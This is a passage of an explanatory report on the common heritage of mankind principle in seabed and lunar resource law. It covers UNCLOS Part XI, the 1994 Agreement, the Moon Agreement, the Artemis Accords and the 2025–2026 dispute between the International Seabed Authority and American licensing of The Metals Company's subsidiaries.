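5. It then pays the ISA 5 percent of the market value of its metals for ten years, and 12 percent after that. Alternatively, it can choose a lower charge combined with a share of its profits.
6. If the Enterprise cannot buy the technology it needs on the open market, the company has to supply its own on fair commercial terms. A developing country that mines the reserved site can ask for the same.

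The two-site rule is like having one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. The company has little reason to offer one good site and one bad one, because it may be left with the bad one. It could still cheat by making the site it wants look poor, so it has to disclose its data.

For 25 years, the quota limited the combined nickel output of seabed mines to the growth in world nickel demand over the five years before the first mine opened, plus 60 percent of any growth after that. If demand rose by 100,000 tonnes in those five years and by 20,000 tonnes afterwards, the quota would be 100,000 plus 12,000, or 112,000 tonnes. The Enterprise had priority for 38,000 tonnes, leaving 74,000 for everyone else. A company that wanted to produce 40,000 tonnes would take more than half of that remainder.

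If the company's metals sold for $400 million a year, it would owe the ISA $20 million a year in the first decade and $48 million a year after that. The ISA would distribute what remained after paying its own expenses.

The Enterprise also needed money to use its site, so the convention's members had to finance its first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Part XI therefore contained the kind of duty that Egypt had failed to get into the Outer Space Treaty.

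Not all of this moved wealth from rich countries to poor ones. The quota protected countries that mined the same metals on land, including Canada and Australia as well as Zambia and Zaire. A poor country that imported nickel would have been better off with more seabed mining and lower prices.

### The American refusal

By 1980 President Carter's negotiators had accepted most of this. Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, and within weeks his administration withdrew from the substantive talks to review the whole text. Its complaints, as Nandan and colleagues list them, included:

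- burdensome regulation of a huge area about which little was known;
- favourable treatment for the Enterprise, partly at the members' expense;
- the compulsory transfer of technology;
- limits on production to protect mines on land;
- no guaranteed American seat on the ISA's Council, its executive body;
- a later review conference that could change the rules for the United States without its consent.

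In January 1982 Reagan said that he still wanted a treaty and set out his conditions. The treaty could not deter mining, and it had to guarantee qualified companies access to the seabed. Each country's influence had to reflect its interests and financial contribution. Amendments had to need the Senate's approval, and the treaty could not set bad precedents for other international organisations. It also had to be able to pass the Senate, which Reagan thought ruled out forced transfers of private technology and funding for national liberation movements.

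The complaint about amendments was the strongest. If the review conference failed to agree within five years, three-quarters of the members could change the mining system for all of them, which few governments would accept on an important subject. The complaint about technology was weaker, because the company would be paid and the duty applied only when the Enterprise could not buy the technology elsewhere. But a company would still lose control over who got its inventions, and "fair" terms might not cover the cost of its earlier failures.

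The developing countries replied that a right to mine was useless without money and machines. Companies in a few rich countries held the technology, so a system of first come, first served would give them the best sites permanently. The Group of 77 also pointed out that the General Assembly had declared the minerals common property in 1970 with no votes against. On that view, a miner who paid a royalty and gave up a site was buying from the owners. Developing countries were also campaigning for a "New International Economic Order" that would give them better terms of trade and more control over resources. They saw the seabed as a chance to put it into practice, which was one reason Washington worried about precedents.

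In March 1982 the American delegation submitted 68 pages of amendments, known from their cover as the Green Book. The Group of 77 rejected them as a basis for negotiation after two days. Canada, Australia and other Western countries, most of them smaller, drafted a compromise that would have met most of Reagan's conditions, but the chief American negotiator, James Malone, refused to consider it. Nandan and colleagues report a view that the negotiations could have produced a deal if the United States had been more flexible. They also note that the unilateral mining laws had made the Group of 77 less willing to compromise.

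The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet bloc abstained. The bloc thought that a resolution accompanying the convention recognised too many early mining sites for Western companies. Moscow had rejected the whole idea of joint ownership in 1968, but its complaint in 1982 was about its share of the sites. Most of the bloc signed the convention that December, and a Soviet state enterprise became one of the first four "pioneer investors" with a registered site, alongside investors from India, France and Japan.

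### The rival laws

The United States had prepared an alternative before Reagan was elected. In June 1980 Carter signed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which let the government license American companies to explore the international seabed and, from 1988, to mine it. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and Italy passed similar laws between 1980 and 1985. These countries coordinated their licences and made agreements to avoid overlapping claims.

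None of these governments claimed to own the seabed. They described their laws as temporary and said they still supported a treaty based on the common heritage of mankind. The laws also included levies to share the proceeds with other countries, but at much lower rates. The American levy was 0.75 percent of the value of the metals, so the $400 million mine in the earlier example would have owed $3 million a year instead of $20 million. The laws set no quota and did not require mining companies to give up a second site or supply technology.

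The Group of 77, the Soviet Union and China called the laws invalid. After the United States licensed companies in areas that others also claimed, the commission preparing for the ISA declared in 1985 that such claims were "wholly illegal". The declaration could not cancel an American licence, but a bank might hesitate to finance a mine if most countries denied the owner's right to it. The 1980 act is still in force and is the legal basis for current American licensing of seabed mining.

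### How wrong the forecasts were

No company opened a commercial mine under either system, although four international consortia with American members spent heavily on exploration in the 1970s. One of them raised about 800 tonnes of nodules in a 1978 test. The CIA built the decade's best-known supposed mining ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, to recover a sunken Soviet submarine, and used nodule mining as a cover story.

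According to the United Nations (2017), a collapse in metal prices and fairly easy access to minerals in developing countries then dampened interest. In February 1968, less than four months after Pardo's speech, the UN Secretary-General had already reported that most people in the business considered the nodules' prospects highly uncertain, perhaps for one or two decades. Even this proved too optimistic, as in December 2022 the International Seabed Authority's *Introduction to Part XI of UNCLOS and the 1994 Agreement* still reported no commercial mining in the Area.

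Some of the arithmetic was doubtful from the start. For 7.9 billion tons of copper to last 6,000 years, the world would have had to use about 1.3 million tons a year, but in 1960 its mines produced roughly three times that. Pardo also repeated Mero's claim that nodules were forming faster than the world was consuming several of their metals. But that growth is spread over the entire ocean floor. A single nodule grows by a few millimetres in a million years, so a mined field would not recover on any useful timescale.

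The metal does exist, and according to the United Nations article, one zone of the eastern Pacific holds more nickel, manganese and cobalt than all known resources on land. Mero and Pardo wrongly assumed that because the ore existed, someone could soon sell it at a profit.

Because of this mistake, negotiators spent years on quotas to prevent a glut that never came and on dividing revenue that did not exist. The mistake also makes it hard to tell whether the common heritage principle restrained anyone. The industrial countries left the nodules where they were, but prices were so low that these countries would probably have done the same without a treaty.

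### What the 1994 Agreement changed

The convention needed 60 ratifications to take effect. By 1989 it had 42, all but Iceland's from developing countries. Together these countries paid 4 percent of the UN's budget, so they could hardly finance the ISA and the Enterprise alone. The Group of 77 had also begun to accept that mining was a distant prospect. In July 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened informal talks with about thirty governments. They identified nine problems, which Nandan and colleagues describe as broadly similar to Reagan's complaints of 1981.

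After fifteen rounds of talks, the General Assembly adopted an agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, including Russia's. The agreement's title refers to the "implementation" of Part XI, but the agreement prevails over Part XI wherever the two conflict.

| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Mines on its own; members finance its first mine | Begins with joint ventures; members owe it no funding; ISA staff perform its duties until it can operate |
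| Two sites | The ISA keeps one | Still keeps one, but the company that surveyed it gets the first offer of a joint venture there with the Enterprise |
| Technology | The company must supply it if the open market cannot | No compulsion; the Enterprise and developing countries buy it or form joint ventures |
| Production | A quota tied to nickel demand | No quota; world trade rules restrict subsidies |
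| Payments | Rates fixed in the treaty; $1 million a year before production | Rates left for later, in line with mining on land; no annual fee before production |
| Mines on land | A system of compensation or other help | Assistance for developing countries from the ISA's surplus |
| Council decisions | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds, but most members of any one interest group can block |
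| United States | No seat guaranteed by name | A seat for the country that had the largest economy in 1994, if it joins |
| Review conference | Three-quarters of members could eventually bind the rest | Removed |

The 1994 agreement kept the ban on national ownership, the ISA's control of mining and the ISA's duty to share the benefits fairly. The 1982 convention forbids any amendment to the basic principle of common heritage, which helps to explain why the negotiators called the agreement an "implementation" rather than an amendment.

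### Gutted or made workable?

Critics say that the principle survived only on paper. In *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction*, Egede and Charles (2021) follow the Indian jurist R. P. Anand in writing that the changes watered it down in practice. The table supports this criticism, since developing countries lost guaranteed money for the Enterprise, a claim on technology and the protection of a quota, while groups of industrial countries gained a veto in the Council. The Enterprise was still not operating in 2021, 27 years after the agreement.

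The International Seabed Authority (ISA) takes the opposite view. It calls the original text so convoluted and detailed that it was "unworkable", and says the agreement removed its more unrealistic provisions. Nandan and colleagues largely agree, though they are hardly neutral, since Satya Nandan led the final negotiations and then ran the ISA, and Michael Lodge was its first legal adviser. The ratification record is independent evidence for this view. No large industrial country had ratified the convention before 1994, but Germany, Japan, France, Britain and Russia all joined within a few years.

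How much the 1994 agreement weakened the common heritage principle depends on which of its promises mattered most. The promise that nobody may own the seabed stayed intact, and it became more valuable once it bound most of the countries able to mine. The agreement removed the fixed rates for sharing proceeds but kept an institution that can set new ones and refuse a contract to a company that won't pay. It most weakened the promise that poor countries would be able to mine for themselves. They can still apply for reserved sites, but they have to find the money and equipment on commercial terms.

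On balance the second reading is stronger, mainly because the developing countries gave up rights that had produced nothing and were unlikely to produce anything. An Enterprise financed by countries that contributed 4 percent of the UN's budget would not have mined much. The critics are still right that the 1994 text was a defeat for developing countries, because Nixon had offered substantial royalties for development in 1970 and the 1994 text left the amount to be decided later.

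The Group of 77 tried to secure something in return. The agreement could take full effect only when 40 states had accepted it, including at least five developed countries that had invested in seabed mining. It met that condition in July 1996, without the United States. The Clinton administration had signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention, but the Senate never voted on either. The United States was a provisional member of the ISA until November 1998, when provisional membership ended for all states, and the Council seat designed for it went to other countries.

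## The Moon Agreement and the dispute over space resources, 1970 to 2026

Diplomats applied the common heritage principle to the Moon while the seabed talks were still going on. The UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement on 5 December 1979, more than two years before governments adopted UNCLOS. No country that has landed a spacecraft safely on the Moon has ratified the agreement.

### Cocca's draft

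Aldo Armando Cocca, an Argentine jurist, made a similar argument about space in 1967, before Pardo's speech on the seabed. He told the Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS that mankind had become a subject of international law, able to hold rights as a state does, and that outer space was its common property. In 1970 he submitted a draft treaty that applied the common heritage principle to natural resources on the Moon and other celestial bodies. All peoples would benefit from these resources, with allowance for the needs of developing countries and the rights of whoever did the work. NASA's summary of Buono's *Governing the Moon* (2024) describes Cocca as the Moon Agreement's most important author.

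Egypt, India and the United States supported his draft, according to *The Negotiation of the "Moon Agreement"* (Tuerk, 2009). The Soviet Union submitted its own draft in 1971. It would have barred states, organisations and individuals from owning, selling or leasing any part of the Moon's surface or subsoil. But the Soviet draft left out the common heritage of mankind and made no provision for commercial mining.

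The United States did not yet object to sharing. In 1972 it proposed that the parties meet to negotiate "international sharing of the benefits" once a third of them thought that practical use of the resources was under way or likely within two years. Under the proposal, anyone could go on using the resources until then. The United States was trying to avoid a moratorium like the one the General Assembly had declared for the seabed.

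India wanted that, and argued in 1973 that nobody should exploit the resources except under an international regime. The talks stayed deadlocked over common heritage until 1978, when Tuerk, then an Austrian delegate, circulated a compromise. Under his text, the common heritage principle "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement", so its meaning on the Moon would not depend on what governments decided about the seabed. The text also postponed the rules on mining until they were needed. Developing countries then stopped insisting on a moratorium. COPUOS approved the text by consensus, with both superpowers taking part, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote.

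### What Article 11 says

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) uses both rival phrases. Article 4 calls the exploration and use of the Moon "the province of all mankind", as the Outer Space Treaty does. Article 11 calls the Moon itself and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". This matches Gabrynowicz's distinction between activities and material things. The agreement also covers the other bodies in the solar system, except the Earth.

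| | Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Moon Agreement (1979) | UNCLOS, Part XI (1982) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may own the ground | No state | No state, organisation, company or person | No state, company or person |
| Who may own the minerals | Not stated | Nobody, while they are "in place" | Mankind, until a miner recovers them under the ISA's rules |
| Who permits mining | The company's own government | A future international regime | The ISA |
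| Who gets the proceeds | Not stated | All parties, through "equitable sharing" | The miner, after payments that the ISA distributes |

The parties to the Moon Agreement "undertake to establish" a regime to govern the exploitation of the Moon's resources when exploitation "is about to become feasible". The regime must give special consideration both to developing countries and to countries that contributed to exploring the Moon, so equitable sharing does not mean equal shares. The agreement has no counterpart to the Enterprise, the production quota or the compulsory sale of technology in the seabed text.

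The Moon Agreement also has no clause forbidding mining before the regime exists. Article 6 expressly lets scientific missions use lunar minerals in quantities that suit their needs. But a company that started mining early could not be sure of keeping all its profits, because Article 11 requires all resource activities to be compatible with the purposes of the future regime, which include sharing the benefits.

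The agreement does not specify who decides when mining is about to become feasible, or what happens if the parties cannot agree on a regime. A commentary titled *Agreement governing the activities of states on the Moon* calls the text conservative and its guidelines on resources imprecise.

### Why the superpowers stayed out

The Soviet government said that it could not accept concepts taken from other branches of law, and it never signed. It probably also wanted to avoid being outvoted. Developing countries had asked for an authority to supervise lunar mining on behalf of mankind, as they had for the seabed, and they would have had most of the votes in it. The compromise left open the possibility of such an authority.

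In the United States, the opposition came from outside the government. The L-5 Society, a group of space enthusiasts, wanted to build colonies in orbit, as the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill had proposed in 1974. It hired the lawyer Leigh Ratiner, who told senators in the summer of 1980 that ratifying the agreement would mean buying "a pig in a poke". He argued that no company would invest billions of dollars before it knew the rules for extracting resources, and he wanted governments to settle what "common heritage" meant first.

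Alexander Haig, then president of the aerospace company United Technologies, wrote to the State Department that developing countries meant to gain control of raw materials and a right to the technology for exploiting them. Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, warned that the Moon Agreement would favour the Soviet Union. They wrote that it would discourage the private companies the United States relied on, while the Soviet state could mine under the guise of science.

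State Department officials replied that the agreement didn't threaten free enterprise. One aide said companies could "still make a buck off the moon", according to *The Province of All Mankind*. The lobbying worked anyway. A third of the Foreign Relations Committee promised in writing to oppose ratification, and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, rejected the agreement. No president has sent it to the Senate.

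The officials were right that the text contained no ban, and Haig's complaint about technology fits the seabed draft much better than the Moon Agreement. The fear of a Soviet advantage was also weak, since the Soviet Union was refusing to join too. Ratiner's argument about uncertainty was better, because ratifying would have committed the United States to create a system of sharing without knowing its terms, and the seabed talks were showing how much other governments might demand. Christopher Pinto, the Sri Lankan ambassador, had told Americans about the seabed's nodules, "If you take them away, you take away my property."

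Both superpowers accepted the "province of all mankind" in 1967, when it barred them from owning the Moon but let them keep whatever they might earn there. They later refused "common heritage", which came with an undertaking to share. The Soviet position was consistent, but the United States had been willing to discuss sharing in 1972 and turned against it once developing countries had set out what they wanted on the seabed. *Toward Cooperation or Conflict on the Moon?* (Moltz 2009) reports that American critics of UNCLOS later argued that joining it would set a precedent for redistribution on the Moon.

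Tuerk instead attributes the agreement's failure to fading enthusiasm for lunar mining soon after 1979. This helps explain why so few governments ratified it. But when interest revived, the most interested governments wrote their own laws instead of joining.

### Seventeen parties and one withdrawal

The agreement took effect in July 1984, after Austria became the fifth state to ratify it. The United Nations' official list, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, showed 17 parties in January 2025, including Australia, the Netherlands, Mexico, Pakistan and Turkey. France, Guatemala, India and Romania have signed without ratifying. India was one of the principle's main advocates in the 1970s, before it had a lunar programme. Argentina, Cocca's country, has not signed.

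Saudi Arabia joined the Moon Agreement in 2012 and is the only party to have left. It signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring the Moon, on 14 July 2022. On 5 January 2023 it gave notice of its withdrawal from the Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. No state had left any of the five UN space treaties before, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, found the decision not entirely unexpected, given the kingdom's plans for its space industry. Finnigan (2023) welcomed it and suggested that Article 11's rules on resources might be the reason.

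A June 2026 copy of the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* shows no further withdrawals. (It also lists Colombia as a party from March 2024. The UN list does not, and the entry looks like a confusion with the 1967 treaty.)

In 2008 a group of parties to the agreement tried to make it more attractive by declaring that it allows private companies to explore the Moon and sell its resources, provided they respect the common heritage principle. The declaration answers the charge that the agreement bans business, but it leaves open what a company would owe. Modern Diplomacy's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), which supports the agreement, concedes that the agreement is incomplete without rules for private activity, and that mining interests fear a tax to benefit poorer countries.

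Tuerk says the negotiators required only five ratifications for the agreement to take effect because they expected it to apply to every state. The United States has tried to keep it from applying to every state. In April 2020 President Trump ordered the State Department to object whenever another government treated the agreement as customary law, which can bind states that have not joined a treaty.

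### Free to choose

Developing countries returned to the benefit clause of the Outer Space Treaty, which bound the space powers, and asked how to apply it with particular attention to their own needs. By 1992 this question was a separate item on the Legal Subcommittee's agenda (United Nations, 1992). The General Assembly adopted the resulting declaration on 13 December 1996. It repeats that exploration should benefit all states and asks space powers to promote cooperation with developing countries. But it also leaves states "free to determine all aspects of their participation" in that cooperation and says that contracts should respect rights such as intellectual property. A government could therefore share very little and still comply with the declaration.

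In November 2015 the United States passed a law under which an American company owns any resources it extracts from an asteroid or the Moon, and may use or sell them. The law disclaims American sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, as did the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021.

Supporters compare mining in space to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the water. Critics, including Russia, answer that the Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation "by any other means", and that a government has no authority to grant property in a place it cannot own. A miner who removes all the ice from a crater also leaves none for others, whoever owns the crater. Still, the fishing comparison fits the 1967 negotiations fairly well, since most delegations seem to have accepted that "use" included exploitation.

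It does not settle what the miner owes anyone else. The American seabed law of 1980 imposed a small levy to share with other countries, but the 2015 law has none.

The United States promotes its position to other governments through the Artemis Accords, which are not legally binding. Eight countries signed them in October 2020. Their ten principles, listed in SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026), include peaceful purposes, emergency assistance, the release of scientific data and the use of space resources. The Accords state that extracting resources does not "inherently" amount to national appropriation. Signatories promise to share scientific data but not revenue, and the data promise does not cover private companies working on their own behalf.

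The Accords had 61 signatories by April 2026. The list in Forczyk's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* shows that India, Argentina, Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands had signed by late 2023. The last three are still parties to the Moon Agreement. A state can apparently belong to both while nobody is mining the Moon, but it will face a harder choice if one of its companies starts to make money there.

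### The talks in Vienna

A COPUOS working group is drafting principles on space resources for all COPUOS members. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group plans to finish by 2027 and may then send the principles to the General Assembly. Its mandate mentions benefit-sharing only as a possible subject for later work.

*Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) shows how far apart governments were in July 2025. Under the main principles, resource activities shall be "the province of all humankind", with no mention of common heritage. Brackets mark wording still in dispute, including a statement that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations. One delegation had proposed technology transfer and a search for ways to share benefits fairly under UN auspices. Another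 wanted states to consider a special international body to check compliance. The group had not yet discussed either proposal in detail.

The working group also had not agreed on the central claim of the Artemis Accords. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists the sentence about extraction and appropriation among the points that still lacked a common understanding in October 2025.

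Governments repeated the old disagreement at the Legal Subcommittee's session in April 2026, days after American astronauts flew around the Moon. The United States said that existing law was effective and no further binding agreements were necessary, according to the United Nations transcript *Outer Space*. Greece suggested that the working group could take inspiration from the International Seabed Authority and the rules for Antarctica and radio frequencies.

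Steven Freeland, the working group's chair, told the same session that he and his deputy would circulate a consolidated draft by early September and that up to six more meetings would follow, according to a second United Nations transcript, titled *Outer Space*. The principles need the consensus of a 110-member committee, so any member can keep either benefit-sharing or the sentence that the mining states want out of the final text.

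## The International Seabed Authority and unilateral mining, 1994 to 2026

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) began in November 1994 with a duty to share the proceeds of mining in the Area. It has never had any to share, because nobody has mined there commercially. It did not have to defend its exclusive right to license such mining until April 2025, when the United States, which has never joined UNCLOS, set out to license mining in the Area under its own law.

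### What the ISA has done

Every party to UNCLOS belongs to the ISA. By July 2026 its members were 172 states, the European Union, Niue, the Cook Islands and Palestine, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The members adopted rules for exploring nodules in 2000, and later for two other kinds of deposit. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports that the ISA has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors under these rules. The contractors include government bodies from Germany, China and South Korea, as well as private companies.

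An exploration contract lasts fifteen years, and the ISA's Council can extend it by five. The holder gets the exclusive right to explore a site but must report on its work each year and train people from developing countries. So far, the ISA has had little to share beyond this training and the contractors' scientific data.

The sites reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries have not been used quite as negotiators intended. The Enterprise has an interim director-general but operates no mine. Developing countries have instead sponsored foreign-owned companies. A Canadian firm, The Metals Company (TMC), explores reserved sites through two subsidiaries. Naoero, the Pacific island state long known as Nauru, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML).

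The ISA still has no rules for commercial mining. Its Council finished a first reading of the full draft in 2024 and a second in July 2025, and was working on a third revision in July 2026. Governments still disagree about environmental limits, test mining and financial terms, among other things. The Council can adopt the rules only by consensus, and 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about life on the deep seabed.

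In the International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026), the Council noted that contractors were slowing their exploration and blaming the delay in adopting rules, and that some had withheld data.

In 2021, Nauru tried to speed up the mining rules by invoking a clause that gives the Council two years to finish them once a state announces that its company intends to apply. If the Council misses the deadline, it must consider an application anyway. The deadline passed in July 2023, and TMC planned to apply in June 2025, according to RNZ (2025). The company turned to the US government instead, and no company has yet asked the ISA for permission to mine.

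### How to divide money that does not exist

Members have not agreed on how to share any future income. The ISA's Finance Committee has been developing a "common heritage fund" to pool the money. The main alternative is to distribute it to states by a formula. In July 2026 Costa Rica, Brazil and several others asked the ISA to study all the options and settle the matter before mining begins.

At the original rate, which no longer applies, the hypothetical mine described earlier would pay the ISA $20 million a year. The secretary-general's revised budget proposal for 2027 and 2028 is $30.7 million, or about $15 million a year, so less than $5 million would remain. An equal split among the 172 member states would give each about $27,000. A split by population would give India more than $800,000 and Naoero, with some 12,000 people, less than ten dollars. UNCLOS requires particular consideration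 for developing countries, so a formula would probably have to consider income too. Even twenty such mines would leave only about $2.2 million per state under an equal split, which is one argument for a fund.

Some developing countries could lose more than they gain from seabed mining. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Council about an economic model in which mines on land lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the ISA would earn. The 1994 Agreement promises assistance to developing countries that suffer such losses. But in July 2026 the Council again failed to agree on how to elect the commission that would assess the losses.

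### Washington's alternative

In March 2025 TMC announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under US law. Leticia Carvalho, the ISA's secretary-general, replied that any unilateral action would violate international law. In April President Trump issued Executive Order 14285, which directed federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

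TMC's subsidiary filed an application to mine that month, according to Energy Daily. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles such applications under the 1980 act. A company needs an exploration licence before it can get a "commercial recovery" permit, which allows it to extract and sell minerals.

NOAA has since certified TMC's application to explore, its first certification under the act since Trump returned to office. Certification is a step towards a licence and does not allow work to begin. On 30 September 2026 two conservation groups sued, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents that the act requires it to make public. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, describes the case in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

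TMC said on 9 November that it expected NOAA to decide on both the licence and the permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other companies have also applied. In June 2026, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. announced that NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance" with the requirements (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

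Most of the interest is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. An analysis by the news site Mongabay, published in The Maritime Executive as *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, found that companies held or had applied for US rights to an area about half the size of what the ISA has designated for mining there. Most of those applications came within eighteen months, whereas the ISA has been issuing contracts for 25 years.

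These areas overlap with one another and with the ISA's. TMC has applied for many of the sites its subsidiaries already hold under ISA contracts, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Other applications cover about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved sites, roughly the size of Scotland. China, Russia and the African members objected to this in July 2026. Eden Charles, the Enterprise's interim head, said Pardo would be turning in his grave if the reserved sites were compromised.

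The United States is also opening its own waters to seabed mining, where it controls the seabed and the common heritage principle does not apply. In November 2026 it awarded its first leases there for deep-sea mineral exploration. One company had bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). It has also planned an auction near the Northern Mariana Islands (Tomesco (2026), in *US opens vast Pacific seabed to mining*). These leases raise environmental objections, but they do not conflict with the ISA's authority.

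### Is the United States bound?

The United States argues, as it long has, that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas and that a treaty it never joined cannot take that freedom away. On this view, the 1980 act only regulates how American companies use that freedom, and a company owns the nodules it raises.

Critics answer that the common heritage principle has become customary law and so binds the United States anyway. The United States voted for the General Assembly's 1970 declaration. The five other countries that had passed rival mining laws all later joined UNCLOS. No other country is known to accept applications to mine the Area on its own authority. France and Spain told the ISA's Council in July 2026 that unilateral activities there fall outside international law.

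The United States has a good reply. A state that objects consistently while a custom is forming can usually avoid being bound by it, and the United States has maintained since 1969 that nobody could forbid mining without its consent. But its record is not entirely consistent. Congress meant the 1980 act as a stopgap until a treaty took over. By signing the 1994 Agreement, the United States also accepted a duty not to defeat the agreement's purpose, though how much of that duty survives after more than thirty years is doubtful.

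There is strong evidence that customary international law bars states from owning the deep seabed, and the United States accepts this rule in its own law. The evidence is weaker that custom allows only the ISA to permit mining. Nearly all the states that follow this second rule have promised to do so by treaty, so their behaviour is little evidence that they would feel bound by it otherwise. The United States therefore has the better argument about licensing, though not an overwhelming one, and no court has decided the question.

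Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that a country can reject the ISA's control of minerals and still have duties under customary international law to prevent harm and assess environmental effects before mining. He bases this partly on American practice and on the 1958 Convention on the High Seas. Mining machines stir up sediment, which would drift beyond any site the United States licensed. Mathlouthi writes as though the United States had already begun to license commercial recovery, which is premature, but his argument does not depend on that. NOAA has announced that it will study the environmental effects of exploration (Stevenson 2026, *NOAA to study environmental effects of deep-sea mining*).

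### Three questions for NORI

Although the ISA cannot investigate the United States, it can investigate its own contractors. On 21 July 2025 its Council ordered an inquiry into whether any of them were at risk of breaking their contracts, including the duty to act in accordance with the multilateral system. By mid-February 2026 all 21 contractors had replied that they knew of no such risk. One of them, NORI, added that the inquiry was unlawful.

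The ISA's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts that advises the Council, then picked out two contractors for further questions. The questions to NORI appear in ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), an order of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In summary, the commission asked:

1. Had NORI done or planned anything, directly or indirectly, that might help someone appropriate part of the Area or its resources outside UNCLOS?
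2. Had it done or planned anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights under its contract?
3. Did any of this include sharing its exploration data with outsiders?

The third question was awkward for TMC because Greenpeace told the Council in July that data NORI had collected under its ISA contract had directly informed the applications of TMC's American subsidiary.

Instead of answering, NORI asked the commission to explain the legal basis for its questions and the procedure it would follow. The commission's chair replied that she could not respond until her colleagues met. In June NORI and TOML became the first contractors to take the ISA to the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber.

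### The orders of 18 July 2026

NORI wanted the judges to suspend the inquiry until they had decided the case. Its lawyers argued that the commission had singled it out without warning and expected it to respond when nobody had explained the case against it. They also said the commission had a conflict of interest, because it was considering whether to extend NORI's contract, which was due to expire on 22 July.

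The ISA's lawyers replied that the ISA had only asked questions and that it was far too early to complain of unfairness. The ISA had offered NORI consultations, which NORI had declined. The lawyers also argued that UNCLOS bars the chamber from reviewing the ISA's discretionary powers, and that deciding what to ask a contractor was one of them.

In a unanimous decision, the eleven judges accepted that they could not second-guess how the ISA used its discretion, but held that it had to follow due process. The ISA had promised to treat NORI fairly, but the judges found the promise too general because the ISA had still not answered NORI's request for an explanation. They ordered the ISA to follow due process in both the inquiry and the contract extension, and to give NORI the information it needed to respond meaningfully. They also told both sides to cooperate and not to make the dispute worse.

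The judges did not stop the inquiry. Nor did they decide whether the ISA had treated NORI unfairly or whether NORI had broken its contract. They have yet to rule on the case itself. The parallel order for TOML covers only the inquiry, according to OGEL's *Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd v International Seabed Authority* (2026).

TMC (2026) welcomed the orders as protection for its subsidiaries' rights, while Greenpeace stressed that the chamber had not ruled on whether the ISA violated those rights. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, gives the reading closest to the orders' text, concluding that they preserve the ISA's supervisory role but add procedural safeguards.

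In the order, the judges wrote that the common heritage principle "determines the legal status of the Area and its resources". They added that a contractor "acquires no independent legal title" to those resources, so its rights depend entirely on the UNCLOS system. Both statements may remain important after the dispute ends. They help the ISA against its own contractors, but they do not settle whether the United States is bound, because the judges were interpreting a treaty that it has not joined.

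### What the ISA can threaten

Two days after the orders, the Council extended NORI's contract for five years from 22 July, according to the International Seabed Authority (2026). A contractor qualifies for an extension if it has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish for reasons beyond its control. Every applicant cited the lack of mining rules, so the ISA's own delay in adopting them made it harder to refuse anyone. Costa Rica and Chile argued that a contractor's record of compliance should also count.

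On 24 July the Council added that extensions were "strictly without prejudice" to the inquiry. It gave the commission until the end of the first part of its 2027 session to explain its questions and procedure, and the contractors until the end of the second part to respond. NOAA is therefore likely to decide on TMC's applications before the ISA finishes its inquiry.

If the inquiry finds a breach, the Council can terminate a contract or refuse to extend it again. The ISA has also said that it could count such a breach against a company's later applications. Losing its ISA contracts would hurt TMC, which could fall back on them if American policy changes or a court strikes down an American permit. A bank or metal buyer may also prefer an ISA title because nearly every country recognises it.

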